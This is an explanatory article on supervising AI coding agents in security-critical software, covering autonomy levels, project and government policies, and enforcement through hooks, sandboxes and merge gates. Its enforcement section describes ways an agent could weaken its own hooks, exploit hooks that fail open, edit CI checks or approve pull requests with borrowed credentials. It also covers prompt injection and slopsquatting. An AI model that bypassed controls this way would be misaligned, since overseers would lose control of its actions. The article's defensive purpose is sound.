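# Human supervision of AI coding assistants in security-critical software: dependency checks, review of generated tests and limits on autonomy

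## AI coding assistants and the points at which people supervise them

An AI coding assistant is any tool that uses a language model to write or change code. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text, including source code, and produces new text in response to a prompt. Programmers use these tools to write some security-critical software, in which a defect can let an attacker in or cause serious harm. Some of these projects let AI tools contribute only in a supervised role, where the assistant proposes changes and a named person decides what enters the project. People check every piece of third-party code the assistant adds and review the tests it generates, and the project limits what it may do without approval. These restrictions take time and are meant to keep defects out of released software, but whether they do so is an empirical question.

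Software is security-critical because of the consequences of a mistake in it, however small or simple the software is. For example, if the code that resets forgotten passwords fails to check whether a reset link has expired, anyone who finds an old email can take over the account, and ordinary users will notice nothing. Similarly, if a routine that generates encryption keys gets its random numbers from a predictable source, the encrypted messages look as scrambled as ever, but an attacker who can guess the keys can read them. Both programs run and would pass a test of normal use, so somebody has to look for such defects deliberately.

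### From code completion to coding agents

The first widely used assistants offered code completion, suggesting the rest of a line or block while a programmer typed. GitHub's Copilot started this way in 2021. The editor selects which surrounding code to send to the model, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

A coding agent also acts. It edits files, runs commands and installs packages over many steps. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, define an agent as a language model that runs in a loop towards a goal and has access to tools. The program around the model that runs this loop is the harness. One pass goes like this:

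1. The harness sends the model the task, together with a list of the tools it may call.
2. The model's output contains either a tool call (a structured request to read a file, say, or run a command) or a final message.
3. If there is a tool call, the harness carries it out, in some set-ups only after a person has given permission.
4. The harness adds the result to the record of the conversation and sends the whole record back to the model.

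OpenAI's agent Codex works the same way. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls before then. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user asks Claude Code to fix failing tests. The agent may run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. It can run any command that the user could type, including package managers.

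The model produces only text. Every effect on a file or a server passes through the harness, which makes the harness a natural place to put limits. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines a harness as having a loop, tools that can change something outside the model, active selection of what the model receives, and at least one control that works regardless of the model's output, such as a cap on the number of tool calls. An instruction in the prompt doesn't meet that last requirement, and de Macedo ranks it as the weakest form of control. Plain code completion is not a harness under this definition because it runs no loop and changes nothing in the project by itself.

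Harnesses vary greatly in how much control they contain. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines and limits only cost and the number of steps. Codex combines written policy rules, a second language model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files and network connections a command can reach. Even a sandbox may have gaps. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers the agent's built-in command tool, but external tools that users connect must provide their own safeguards.

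### One change, from request to release

Suppose the maintainer of a web service wants users to confirm their logins with a one-time code from a phone app, and asks a coding agent to add this feature.

Maintainers can first supervise the agent when they write the request, by naming files it must not change or asking for a plan before any editing starts. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores the code and proposes a plan without editing the source files.

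Then the agent edits the login code. The maintainer can watch, interrupt, or require action approval, in which a person decides whether to allow a command, a file access or an installation. This is separate from reviewing the resulting code. Claude Code's manual mode asks before each file edit and shell command. In recent versions, Anthropic has made automatic mode the default for interactive sessions. In this mode, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking anyone. A team that never opens the settings may therefore have less human approval than it thinks. Some mistakes at this stage are easy to undo because the harness takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, but the snapshots do not cover databases, deployments or other remote systems.

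The new login code needs a library that generates one-time codes. This library is a dependency, meaning third-party code that a project downloads and uses. The project's manifest lists the dependencies it asks for, and its lockfile records the exact versions installed. Packages usually come from a registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. *Threats overview*, part of the SLSA framework for securing the path from source code to finished package, describes the registry's function as turning a package name, which can refer to different contents over time, into one fixed file. A person can check the name, version and publisher before the agent installs anything, which matters because some packages run code during installation, long before anyone reads the proposed change. Models also sometimes name packages that do not exist, which is called package hallucination,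 and an attacker can register the invented name.

The next point of supervision is the tests, which are pieces of code that run part of the program and compare the result with an expected one. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes an agent that edits until the code compiles and then keeps going until the tests pass, and notes that the agent may have written those tests itself. If the agent has misread the request, the code and the test can contain the same misreading, and the test will pass. The part of a test that states the correct result is called the test oracle, and finding a trustworthy one is an old problem in testing. A person can compare the expected results with the original request, or write the important tests by hand.

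When the agent finishes, it opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes for others to review. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes it as a place to discuss the changes before they become part of the project. The reviewer sees which lines changed, but those lines don't include the commands the agent ran while working.

Merging puts the change into the main code. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* explains that a repository can keep the merge button disabled until another collaborator has approved the change and the automated checks have passed. GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* describes auto-merge, which completes the merge as soon as the requirements are met. If those requirements do not include human review, no person needs to act at this point.

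The last step is the release, when the project builds the merged code into a package and publishes it. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* warns that the source may not reflect what its producers intended, or that the build may use the wrong sources or dependencies. In an example from SLSA, an attacker compromises the build of a library, and every program that loads the library then contains the attacker's code, although nobody changed those programs. A person can still hold back a release before it is published, but afterwards the project can only repair the damage.

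### What each restriction guards against

Dependency checks guard against malicious packages with plausible names and outdated packages with known vulnerabilities. A reviewer of a pull request might see only one new line in the manifest, but that line can bring in thousands of lines of code that nobody on the project wrote.

Human review of generated tests guards against false assurance. If a test is written to match what the code does instead of what it should do, a defect in the code becomes the expected result. A programmer who later corrects the code may see the test fail and put the defect back.

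Limits on autonomy guard against harm that an agent does while it is working, such as deleting a database or sending a password to an outside server. Code review cannot prevent this harm because it happens before a pull request exists, and it may never show up as a defect in the code.

Mandl and Mandl (2026), in *AI-driven Software Development*, recommend similar safeguards: review of generated tests, narrow permissions, sandboxes, and human approval for changes close to production. They draw on the research literature, their project experience and the case of one company, and they say the company's case does not validate their model. They argue for the safeguards but do not measure their effect.

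### Five levels of autonomy

"Human supervision" can mean anything from writing most of the code oneself to glancing at a log. Graded scales of automation are an old way to define it more precisely. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines by the user's role. The 2025 paper illustrates these levels with an agent that researches an economic question. Applied to programming, they are roughly as follows.

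| Level | Person's role | Division of the work | Person's means of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person plans and writes; the assistant helps on request | Accepts or rejects each suggestion |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and both write | Edits the plan, takes over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes, and asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, pauses the work, requests changes |
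| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | Supplies credentials, approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Reads logs, can switch the agent off |

A supervised role is compatible with levels 1 to 4 but not with level 5, where nobody can refuse a change. Level 4 only just qualifies. Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users may approve actions with little care, and they consider this level best for work with many low-stakes decisions. For high-stakes work that needs expertise, they point to level 1. A security-critical project in which the only human act is clicking "approve" is therefore doing high-stakes work at a level they associate with low stakes.

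One project can also use several levels at once. An agent might edit files in a sandbox with nobody watching (level 5 for that step), need permission to install a package (level 4), and then submit a pull request that a maintainer reworks line by line. The phrase "supervised role" is accurate for this arrangement but omits most of the useful detail, so a useful policy sets a level for each kind of action.

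Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still be required to ask before every step. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is what an agent can do with its tools. Cutting off an agent's network access reduces its agency, while requiring it to ask before using the network reduces its autonomy. Projects that "limit autonomy" often do both, but only the requirement to ask depends on a person's attention. The essay is conceptual and does not examine whether work done at lower levels of autonomy contains fewer defects.

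### Counting the defects that escape

A defect is a flaw in the code that makes the program behave differently from what its users or makers need, which includes letting someone do what they should not. An escaped defect is one that every check before the merge misses, so that it enters the main code. A simple model connects the number of escaped defects to the things a restriction can influence:

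**escaped defects = changes × defects per change × (1 − share caught)**

Suppose a project merges 200 changes a year, with one defect for every ten changes as first written, or 20 defects in total. Reviewers catch 60% of them, and 8 escape. Then the project adopts a coding agent, and the number of changes doubles to 400. If the defect rate and the share caught stay the same, 16 defects escape, even though the agent's code is no worse than the old code. To return to 8, the project would have to halve the defects per change or raise the share caught to 80%. But reviewers with twice as much to read might well catch a smaller share.

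If the project adds a second check that would catch half of all defects on its own, the reviewers miss 40% and the new check misses 50%, so 20% of the defects get through (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2) and the count is back at 8. This calculation assumes that the misses are independent, meaning the second check is as likely to miss a defect the reviewers missed as one they caught. If the new check catches only defects the reviewers would have caught anyway, 16 still escape. If it catches everything they miss, none escape. Obvious possible sources of shared misses are tests written by the same agent as the code and a tired reviewer who approves the code and then the tests.

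To show that a restriction works, researchers would compare similar changes made with and without it, counting the defects found afterwards over the same period and by the same method. Random assignment would be best because projects tend to reserve their strictest rules for their riskiest code, which can make a good rule look harmful. A useless rule can also look effective if careful teams adopt more rules and write better code anyway. The comparison should include both total defects and defects per change, since a rule that merely slows the project down will reduce the total. It should also cover a long period, because security defects can go unnoticed for years.

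Evidence of this kind is hard to collect, so studies often measure a proxy that is easier to count but may not track escaped defects. One proxy is the share of stale dependencies, declared versions that exclude the latest stable release. A stale version may have no known vulnerability, and an attacker may have tampered with the newest release. Test coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, has a similar weakness, because a test can execute every line but check the result against a wrong value or not check it at all. Mandl and Mandl reject the amount of generated code as a measure of success and list better measures, including defect density (defects relative to the size of the code) and change failure rate (the share of changes that cause a failure once in use). Both measure outcomes, but test coverage, which is also on their list, is a proxy. Higher coverage supports a restriction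 only to the extent that other evidence links coverage to fewer escaped defects.

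## What projects, governments and standards require

Most of the popular open-source projects have no written rule about AI coding assistants. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars (a rough measure of popularity) that were still active in 2026 and found an AI policy for contributors in 118 of them. Of the 118 policies, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions and 22% discourage them. About half (51%) require contributors to disclose AI use, and 74% require a human in the loop (88 projects, or about 9% of the repositories studied).

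"Human in the loop" usually means only that the contributor must read the assistant's output, understand it and be able to explain it before asking for a review. This adds a check, but the contributor also gave the assistant the task and may misunderstand it in the same way. The project's ordinary rules determine whether a second person reviews the code. Hora and Robbes also found vague wording about when contributors must disclose AI use, such as when it is "significant" or "meaningful".

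Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, studied the reasons behind such policies. They combined Hora and Robbes's data with a volunteer-maintained list of 106 policies and removed duplicates, which left 209 projects. They had Claude Code classify the policies, then checked every case by hand. They found that 42 projects prohibit AI contributions and 34 regulate them, accepting AI-assisted work only if the contributor understands and takes responsibility for it. The other 133 permit AI contributions or have no clear position. These counts don't show how common each position is among all projects, since the volunteers' list contains many bans.

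The projects that permit AI gave no reasons for doing so. The others gave these:

| Reason | Projects that prohibit (42) | Projects that regulate (34) |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on maintainers | 34 | 30 |
| Code quality and correctness | 33 | 34 |
| Contributors must understand their code | not listed | 34 |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 | 9 |
| Certifying the right to submit the code | 15 | not listed |
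| Trust and dialogue between people | 15 | 14 |
| Contributors' learning | 14 | 12 |
| Ethics (labour, consent, environment) | 8 | not listed |
| Security | 3 | not listed |

Only three of the 42 projects named security as a primary concern. Robles and German associate this objection with the security-critical projects in their sample, such as operating systems and password managers, where AI-generated code might contain subtle vulnerabilities that a superficial review would miss. For example, the policy of postmarketOS, an operating system for phones, includes the complaint that people who use AI often fail to make sure their changes are unlikely to introduce security bugs. The count of three probably understates the concern, because 33 projects cited quality, and a subtle error in an operating system is often a security problem too.

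Robles and German also sorted the bans by their main reason, which was quality for 18, legal uncertainty for 16 and ethics for 8. Better code would therefore not remove the main reason for 24 of the 42 bans.

### Policies of individual projects

Gentoo, a Linux-based operating system, bans all AI-generated contributions. Its council approved the ban unanimously on 14 April 2024, and *AI policy approved* (Górny, 2024) announced it two days later. Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) cites concerns about copyright, ethics and quality. The quality concern is that language models produce plausible but meaningless content, and that developers and users would have to spend an unfair amount of effort finding the mistakes. The ban covers only contributions to Gentoo itself. Gentoo still distributes programs whose own developers use AI tools, so AI-generated code can reach its users.

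QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, declines any contribution for legal reasons if it knows or suspects that AI generated part of it. The rule dates from a June 2025 patch (a proposed change sent as text) to QEMU's *docs*, and QEMU's *Code provenance* still contained it in August 2026. Contributors must sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code. QEMU considers it unclear how anyone could sign this for a model's output while the copyright status of that output is unsettled. Contributors may still use AI for research, static analysis (examining code without running it) and debugging, as long as none of the output ends up in the contribution.

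In May 2026, a patch to QEMU's *docs/devel* proposed relaxing the project's ban on AI-generated contributions for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes, where the project could easily undo the effects of a copyright violation. A second version limited the bug fixes to 20 lines, not counting tests. Exempting tests makes sense because the ban is about copyright. It would be an odd place to start if QEMU were mainly worried about defects, since a wrong test can hide a defect.

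The Linux kernel uses the same certificate as QEMU but accepts AI-generated code. Its *AI Coding Assistants* document allows only a human to sign the certificate, and that person must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An assistant looking for bugs must try to write a small program that demonstrates any nontrivial bug it finds, then write a fix, test the fix and state what it could not test. It must leave the result to a person and never send anything itself. These instructions depend on the assistant reading and following them, and de Macedo ranks instructions in a prompt as the weakest form of control.

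A companion document, the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, asks contributors to state which tools they used, which parts of the change came from them and how they tested the result. Maintainers can treat the change like any other, ask for more testing or reject it outright. Contributors should expect more scrutiny when a tool generated more of the change. Linus Torvalds merged these guidelines on 10 February 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/generated-content.rst*.

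The kernel's rules have changed since then. In July, Brauner (2026) proposed in *coding-assistants* that contributors no longer have to name the model they used, because naming it gave software companies free advertising and provided little useful information. By September, the Linux kernel's *coding assistants* asked for the general label "Assisted-by: LLM".

LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers (programs that translate source code into machine code), adopted its policy in January 2026. According to the message accompanying *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the project saw more AI-assisted nuisance contributions over the course of 2025 and had managed without a formal ban on them until then. The policy requires contributors to read and review everything a model generated before asking anyone else to look at it. Its "golden rule" is that the benefit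 of a contribution must outweigh the time reviewers spend on it. Maintainers can reply to a pull request that breaks the policy with a standard message asking for more justification, and moderators can eventually lock the conversation.

LLVM also bans agents that act in its repositories and forums without human approval, including automated reviewers that publish comments nobody has checked. One of LLVM's examples of a good contribution is a pull request that includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation preserves a program's meaning. With such a proof, the reviewer doesn't have to trust the contributor or the AI's explanation.

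The Python package manager uv also refuses autonomous agents. Hora and Robbes quote its policy, which cites the "foundational nature" of the projects it covers as the reason for requiring a human who understands the AI's work. That reason makes sense for uv, because a defect in a package manager can affect every project that uses it. A July 2026 copy of rust-analyzer's *AI POLICY* has nearly the same wording. The maintainers of rust-analyzer, a tool for editing Rust code, close any pull request they believe an agent opened on its own, and they expect people to answer maintainers' questions in their own words.

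The *ai policy* of BeeWare, which makes tools for writing apps in Python, allows some use of autonomous agents and holds the person who runs an agent responsible for whatever it posts. uv's rule instead requires someone to understand the work before it is submitted. For security-critical software, uv's rule is much more useful, because holding someone responsible afterwards doesn't remove a vulnerability.

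The Gentoo, QEMU, kernel and LLVM policies have no rule about dependencies that an assistant adds, and none requires a separate person to review generated tests. Meltano's *agentic coding*, a guide for contributors to a data-processing tool, warns that agents may invent package names and asks people to double-check them. It also requires a human to review the final changes. Overall, project policies cover responsibility, disclosure and autonomy much more thoroughly than dependencies and tests.

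### Government guidance and standards

The UK's environment department, Defra, has more specific rules for its software teams. Its *Security* guidance requires AI-generated code to pass the same security checks as human-written code. Teams must run SonarQube, a static analysis tool, on all AI-generated code before merging. They must also scan every dependency for known vulnerabilities and have a human review the code. Security-critical paths require a second reviewer.

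Defra also wants a person to approve any model output before it can change a database, run a command or merge code. The reason it gives is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or a comment in a file. Defra notes that nobody can fully prevent this. The rule is stricter than some agents' default settings, so a Defra team that uses Claude Code, for instance, would need to switch from automatic to manual mode. The guidance doesn't cover who should review generated tests.

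On 1 August 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a guide to writing instructions for AI coding assistants, with sample text for developers to paste into an assistant's configuration (OpenSSF, 2025). Under the sample text, the assistant should prefer popular, trusted libraries, specify their versions and avoid adding packages that may be malicious or hallucinated. It should also write unit tests for security-critical functions, including negative tests, which check that the code fails safely when it gets bad input. The developer then asks the assistant to find and fix problems in its own answer.

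Unlike Defra's requirement, this one is addressed to the model. An instruction not to add hallucinated packages can help only as far as the model can tell which packages exist. When a model reviews its own answer, it may well miss the same defects again. OpenSSF acknowledges that its recommendations come from expert opinion and the literature, and asks for experiments to improve them. It also quotes a warning from the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, that "AI coding assistants are no substitute for experienced developers."

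General standards for secure software mostly don't mention AI coding assistants. Version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework, a list of recommended practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), came out in February 2022, before coding agents were in common use. It recommends that organisations verify third-party components, review or analyse their code for vulnerabilities and test the finished program. It also recommends having software designs reviewed by a qualified person who was not involved in the design, by an automated process, or by both.

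In July 2024, NIST added a profile for AI that mainly covers how to develop AI models securely, including their training data. The profile doesn't distinguish between AI-generated and human-written source code, because NIST assumes that developers should evaluate all code before using it. It therefore offers little specific advice on supervising a coding agent.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is legally binding on manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include most commercial software and connected devices. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, so that these don't compromise the product's security. They must also list the product's components in a software bill of materials that covers at least the direct dependencies, and regularly test and review the product's security. As adopted, the act requires manufacturers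 to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, and its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

The act has no rule about AI coding assistants, but it makes no exception for them. If an agent adds a malicious package to a product, the manufacturer is as responsible as if an employee had added it. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is outside most of the act, so many of the projects in the policy studies don't have this responsibility, though a company that builds their code into a product does.

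The strictest rules on independent checking come from safety standards. DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. It sorts software into five levels, A to E, by how serious the effects of a failure would be. Level A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, has 71 objectives. The project must meet 30 of them "with independence", which means that someone other than the item's developer, or a tool that does equivalent work, must verify the item. At Level D, only 2 of 26 objectives need independence.

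DO-178C also addresses the problem of tests that repeat the code's mistakes. Testers must derive each test and its expected result from the written requirements, not from what the code does. They then look for gaps by measuring which parts of the code the tests executed. If some code was never executed, they have to find out why. A test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

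It is less clear how these rules apply to coding agents. If one agent writes the code and a second agent based on the same model writes the tests, the standard doesn't settle whether this counts as independent. The two could easily misread a requirement in the same way. DO-178C requires a project to formally qualify a tool if it replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a language model would be very difficult, but a team can avoid it by fully verifying the assistant's code with the usual methods.

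| Text | Names AI coding tools | Dependencies | Tests | Independent review | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defra | Yes | Scan every one | No rule on generated tests | Second reviewer for security-critical paths | Guidance for Defra's own teams |
| OpenSSF | Yes | Prefer trusted packages, specify versions | Assistant writes tests, including negative ones | Assistant reviews its own answer | No |
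| NIST framework and AI profile | Only to treat AI-generated code like other code | Verify third-party components | Test the finished program | For designs, a person not involved, an automated process or both | No, unless a contract requires it |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Due diligence and a list of components | Regular security tests | Outside assessment for some classes of product | Yes, for manufacturers |
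| DO-178C | No | Reused software must also meet the objectives | Derived from requirements | For 30 of 71 objectives at Level A | In practice, through aircraft certification |

Only the texts with the least legal force mention AI tools specifically, so a company in a regulated field may have to work out for itself how an old requirement for independence applies to an AI agent.

### Ban, supervise or treat AI like any other tool

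The practical argument for a ban is about reviewers' time. Writing a plausible change used to take effort, which filtered out many people who weren't serious. Robles and German argue that AI has made changes easier to produce but not easier to review, so effort is no longer a reliable sign of quality or commitment. In the model of escaped defects, a ban keeps the number of changes down and may also help reviewers catch a larger share of the defects. The Zig programming language project, which has a ban, adds that its reviewers spend time on newcomers' code partly to train future maintainers, and that this time is wasted if the newcomer only passes the comments to a model.

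However, a ban is hard to enforce. Maintainers often can't tell whether a careful contributor used AI, and a rule like QEMU's, which extends to suspected use, can lead them to reject work that a person wrote. The people who obey a ban are likely to be the honest ones, who might also have followed a rule to check their code carefully. A ban can also shut out people who need AI to overcome a language barrier or a gap in their knowledge. And it leaves in place any defects that AI-written fixes would have removed, which could matter a lot for a project with too few volunteers to fix its known bugs.

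The legal argument for a ban has no bearing on whether a ban reduces defects. The kernel project responds to it by requiring a human to certify the code and accept responsibility, but this doesn't settle who owns the copyright. According to the proposal to relax QEMU's ban, that question is still open, but the risk now looks smaller because projects that accept AI-generated code have had no serious legal trouble so far. The proposal also warns that even an unfounded dispute would distract a community of individual developers for a long time.

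Supporters of supervision think the problem is people submitting code they don't understand, whatever tool they used. If contributors have to check the code first, some defects never reach the maintainers, and the maintainers have someone who can answer questions. But contributors can also use AI to write the explanation, the tests and the replies to reviewers, so Robles and German consider disclosure insufficient and suggest that projects may need stronger evidence that contributors understand their work. Some projects, such as rust-analyzer, require people to write their own replies, but this rule is about as hard to enforce as a ban.

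Supervision by the contributor is also not independent in the sense of DO-178C, so a security-critical project that relies on it still needs someone else to review the code. Five projects in Robles and German's sample, including the terminal program Ghostty, exempt their trusted maintainers from the strict rules on AI. Experience is a good reason to trust someone's judgment, but maintainers can often merge changes with fewer checks than outsiders, so their mistakes may reach the main code more easily.

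Some developers would prefer no special rule. When Gilbert (2025), in *docs*, proposed a disclosure label for the kernel in July 2025, Konstantin Ryabitsev replied that the kernel already receives a lot of automatically generated content, including unit tests, without requiring labels. ClickHouse, a database project, regards AI as a normal tool like a keyboard and doesn't require disclosure. Hansen, presenting a draft of the kernel's guidelines in *Documentation*, noted that they contain "fundamentally no new or unique rules".

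An advantage of this position is that reviewers judge the code itself. A vulnerability is equally dangerous whoever wrote it, and a good review process should catch it. But this works only if the existing process can cope with more code, and LLVM's experience in 2025 suggests that it sometimes can't. A project can respond without a rule about AI. Hora and Robbes found projects that limit the number of pull requests per contributor or require approval before someone can contribute. Maintainers don't have to guess who used a model, because such limits apply to everyone, but the limits also slow down careful contributors.

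For ordinary code, treating AI-assisted contributions like any others, with a limit on volume, seems sensible. The case for extra rules about agents is stronger in security-critical code, because code review comes too late to prevent harm that an agent does while working. This is a reason to limit what agents may do, which few of the project policies cover in detail, but not to ban text that a model wrote and a person checked.

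These documents cannot show how well the rules work. A policy states what an organisation wants, but people may ignore it or follow it only formally. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, who pushed for the kernel's policy, promised to write it down without committing to enforce it, and the discussion of Brauner's patch mentions at least one maintainer who removes the AI labels before applying changes. Neither of the policy studies measured defects. Even a count of defects before and after a policy would be hard to interpret, because projects like LLVM adopted their rules while low-quality contributions were increasing and AI tools were changing.

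## How a repository enforces the restrictions

A written policy has an effect only when a person or a program acts on it. The Linux kernel's instructions to AI coding assistants work if the assistant follows them. Defra's rule that teams must scan code before merging is easier to guarantee, because a repository can run the scan itself and refuse the merge if it fails. From weakest to strongest, the usual means of enforcement are:

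| Means | Who or what decides | When it acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a prompt or project file | The model | While the model produces its output | Any violation, because no program compares the output with the instruction |
| Permission prompt | The person at the keyboard | Before one action | What the command does once it runs |
| Hook | A program the team wrote | Usually before an action | Actions it doesn't recognise |
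| Sandbox with limited credentials and network access | The operating system, using a list written in advance | While a command runs | Whether a permitted edit is correct |
| Merge gate | An automated check | Before the merge | Commands the agent ran, and defects nobody wrote a check for |
| Code-owner approval on a protected branch | A named person | Before the merge | Commands the agent ran, and whatever the person overlooks |

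The strongest control is the one that is hardest for a coding agent to get around, but it isn't necessarily the most useful. A rule about merging, for example, can't stop an agent from deleting a database before it tries to merge anything. A security-critical project therefore needs at least one control that acts before commands run and another that acts before code enters the project.

### Instructions and permission prompts

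Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and other agents have similar files. Anthropic describes the contents as context rather than enforced configuration and doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them, especially if the instructions are vague or contradict each other. The harness adds the file to the conversation as ordinary text, alongside the task, the source code, error messages and anything an attacker has hidden in a web page, and the model produces its next output from all of it.

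Assistants follow long instruction files less reliably, and Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file. When the harness condenses a long conversation to save space, it reloads the main project file but may lose a rule that somebody typed only in the chat.

Instruction files are still the right place for rules that no program can test, such as a preference for simple designs. Anthropic advises putting code style and quality guidelines there, and forbidden commands and sandboxing in the settings, which the harness enforces regardless of what the model outputs. The files also need protection. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, treats them as security-critical in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* because anyone who can change one can steer every later session.

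The harness generates permission prompts, so the model can't leave them out, but the person who answers may be inattentive or not know enough to answer well. For example, a prompt might show the command that installs a package but not the code that the package will run during installation. For actions that should never happen, an administrator can add a rule to Claude Code's managed settings that denies the command to every user, so blocking it doesn't depend on how someone answers a prompt.

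### Hooks

A hook is a program that the harness always runs at a fixed point and that can block an agent's action. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* calls this "deterministic control". Suppose a team wants to block packages that are less than 30 days old, and the model's output asks to install one:

1. The harness receives the request and finds the hook that applies to shell commands.
2. It starts the team's script and passes it the command.
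3. The script asks the registry when the package first appeared.
4. If the package is too new, the script finishes with exit code 2. (An exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends.) The harness refuses to run the command and sends the script's error message to the model.
5. If the package is old enough, the script finishes with exit code 0, and the command goes through the normal permission check.

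The model only produces text, and none of that text can make the harness skip the hook. If the rule is instead written as an instruction to the model, only the model applies it, so a single bad output is enough to break it.

The model may still get around a hook if its permissions are badly chosen. According to Anthropic, Claude Code normally picks up edits to the hook settings automatically, so an agent that can write to the settings file or the hook script might weaken the hook in one step and run the forbidden command in the next. Users can also turn off their own hooks but not those in managed settings, so managed settings are the better place for a security rule.

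Mistakes in the set-up are probably a more common problem. By default, a command goes ahead if a Claude Code hook crashes, takes too long or isn't at the path given in the settings. It also goes ahead if the hook returns exit code 1, even though most Unix programs use 1 to report failure. One misspelled file name can therefore disable the check, and the only sign is an error notice in the session. In recent versions, the setting `onFailure: "block"` stops the action instead, and a team can test it by removing the script.

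A hook also covers only the actions it detects. A script that looks for `pip install` may miss a package that an agent installs by adding it to the manifest and running the project's build command. Anthropic describes its command-matching filter as best-effort and recommends the permission system for strict prohibitions. Some hooks pass the decision to a language model instead of a script. These hooks always run, but the model's answer can be wrong in the same ways as any other model output.

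### Sandboxes and credentials

A sandbox can block an action without recognising the command behind it. If the network is off, every way of downloading a package fails, including ways that nobody thought of. OWASP recommends running agents in containers, virtual machines or temporary cloud workspaces, without access to the developer's SSH keys (which give access to servers) or cloud settings. The agent should get short-lived credentials that cover only the current task. These limits reduce what a malicious package can steal if the agent installs one.

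A sandboxed agent still needs some access to do useful work. To install packages, it has to reach the registry, which also contains malicious packages. To push code, it needs a credential for the repository, and it could push a password along with the code. A sandbox also can't distinguish good edits from bad ones. An agent allowed to edit the login code could remove the line that checks whether a reset link has expired.

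### Merge gates, code owners and protected branches

A merge gate is a check that must pass before a change can enter the main code. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) recommends writing such rules as programs, so that a team can test them and track changes to them. It considers programs well suited to yes-or-no rules and suggests adding reviews by language models and people for less clear cases. For example, a program can check whether the lockfile contains a dependency version with a known vulnerability, but it can't reliably tell whether a new test expects the right result.

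OWASP suggests gates specifically for agents, which flag pull requests that delete tests, reduce the number of comparisons in the tests, or make unrequested changes to lockfiles or build settings. OWASP says reviewers miss such changes because they concentrate on the feature they requested, and calls this the most common review failure with coding agents. It gives no data for that ranking, but the gates take little effort to add.

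An agent can also change the automated checks, because on GitHub the files that define them are part of the repository, and GitHub normally runs the version in the pull request. A person should therefore approve any change to these files. GitHub's CODEOWNERS file assigns parts of the repository to named people, and a protected branch can require their approval before a merge. OWASP recommends code owners for build settings, deployment scripts and agent instruction files. A team that maintains a login service should also assign them to its authentication code, manifest and lockfile. A team can enforce Defra's rule about a second reviewer for security-critical paths by requiring two approvals.

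These rules depend on the agent having its own account. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, but an agent with a maintainer's credentials could approve another agent's pull request, and one with an administrator's credentials could remove the protection. OWASP also doesn't accept an AI reviewer's approval in place of a person's.

OWASP wants projects to record who approved each AI-generated change and which tool and model version produced it. The kernel project no longer asks for the model's name, so anyone comparing kernel defects by model will need another source for that information.

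### Checking a new dependency

When an agent proposes a package, the following order deals with the cheap and decisive questions first.

1. Is the package needed? The programming language or an existing dependency may already do the job. A person who knows the project can answer this best, and a "no" makes the other steps unnecessary.
2. Does the name exist? The registry can answer immediately. This should come before any search for vulnerabilities, because a vulnerability database typically returns an empty result for an invented name, just as it does for a package without known flaws.
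3. Is it the intended project? An attacker may have registered a name that models tend to invent, which is called slopsquatting, or a misspelling of a popular name. The safest route to the right package is a link from the project's own documentation, because the publisher of a fake package can fill its registry page with links to the real project.
4. How old are the package and the release? OWASP advises suspicion if a package is less than 30 days old, has very few downloads, or has a single maintainer with no other packages. The release needs a separate check, since an attacker can add a malicious version to a package that people have trusted for ten years.
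5. Are there known vulnerabilities? OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, accepts a package name and version and returns the recorded flaws. Audit tools such as `npm audit` check a whole project. OWASP warns that models often suggest versions that were current when their training data was collected and have known flaws now.
6. Is there signed provenance? Provenance is a record of the source code and build system that produced a package. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the record.
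7. How is the project maintained? Good signs include recent activity, review of changes, more than one maintainer and a way to report vulnerabilities privately.
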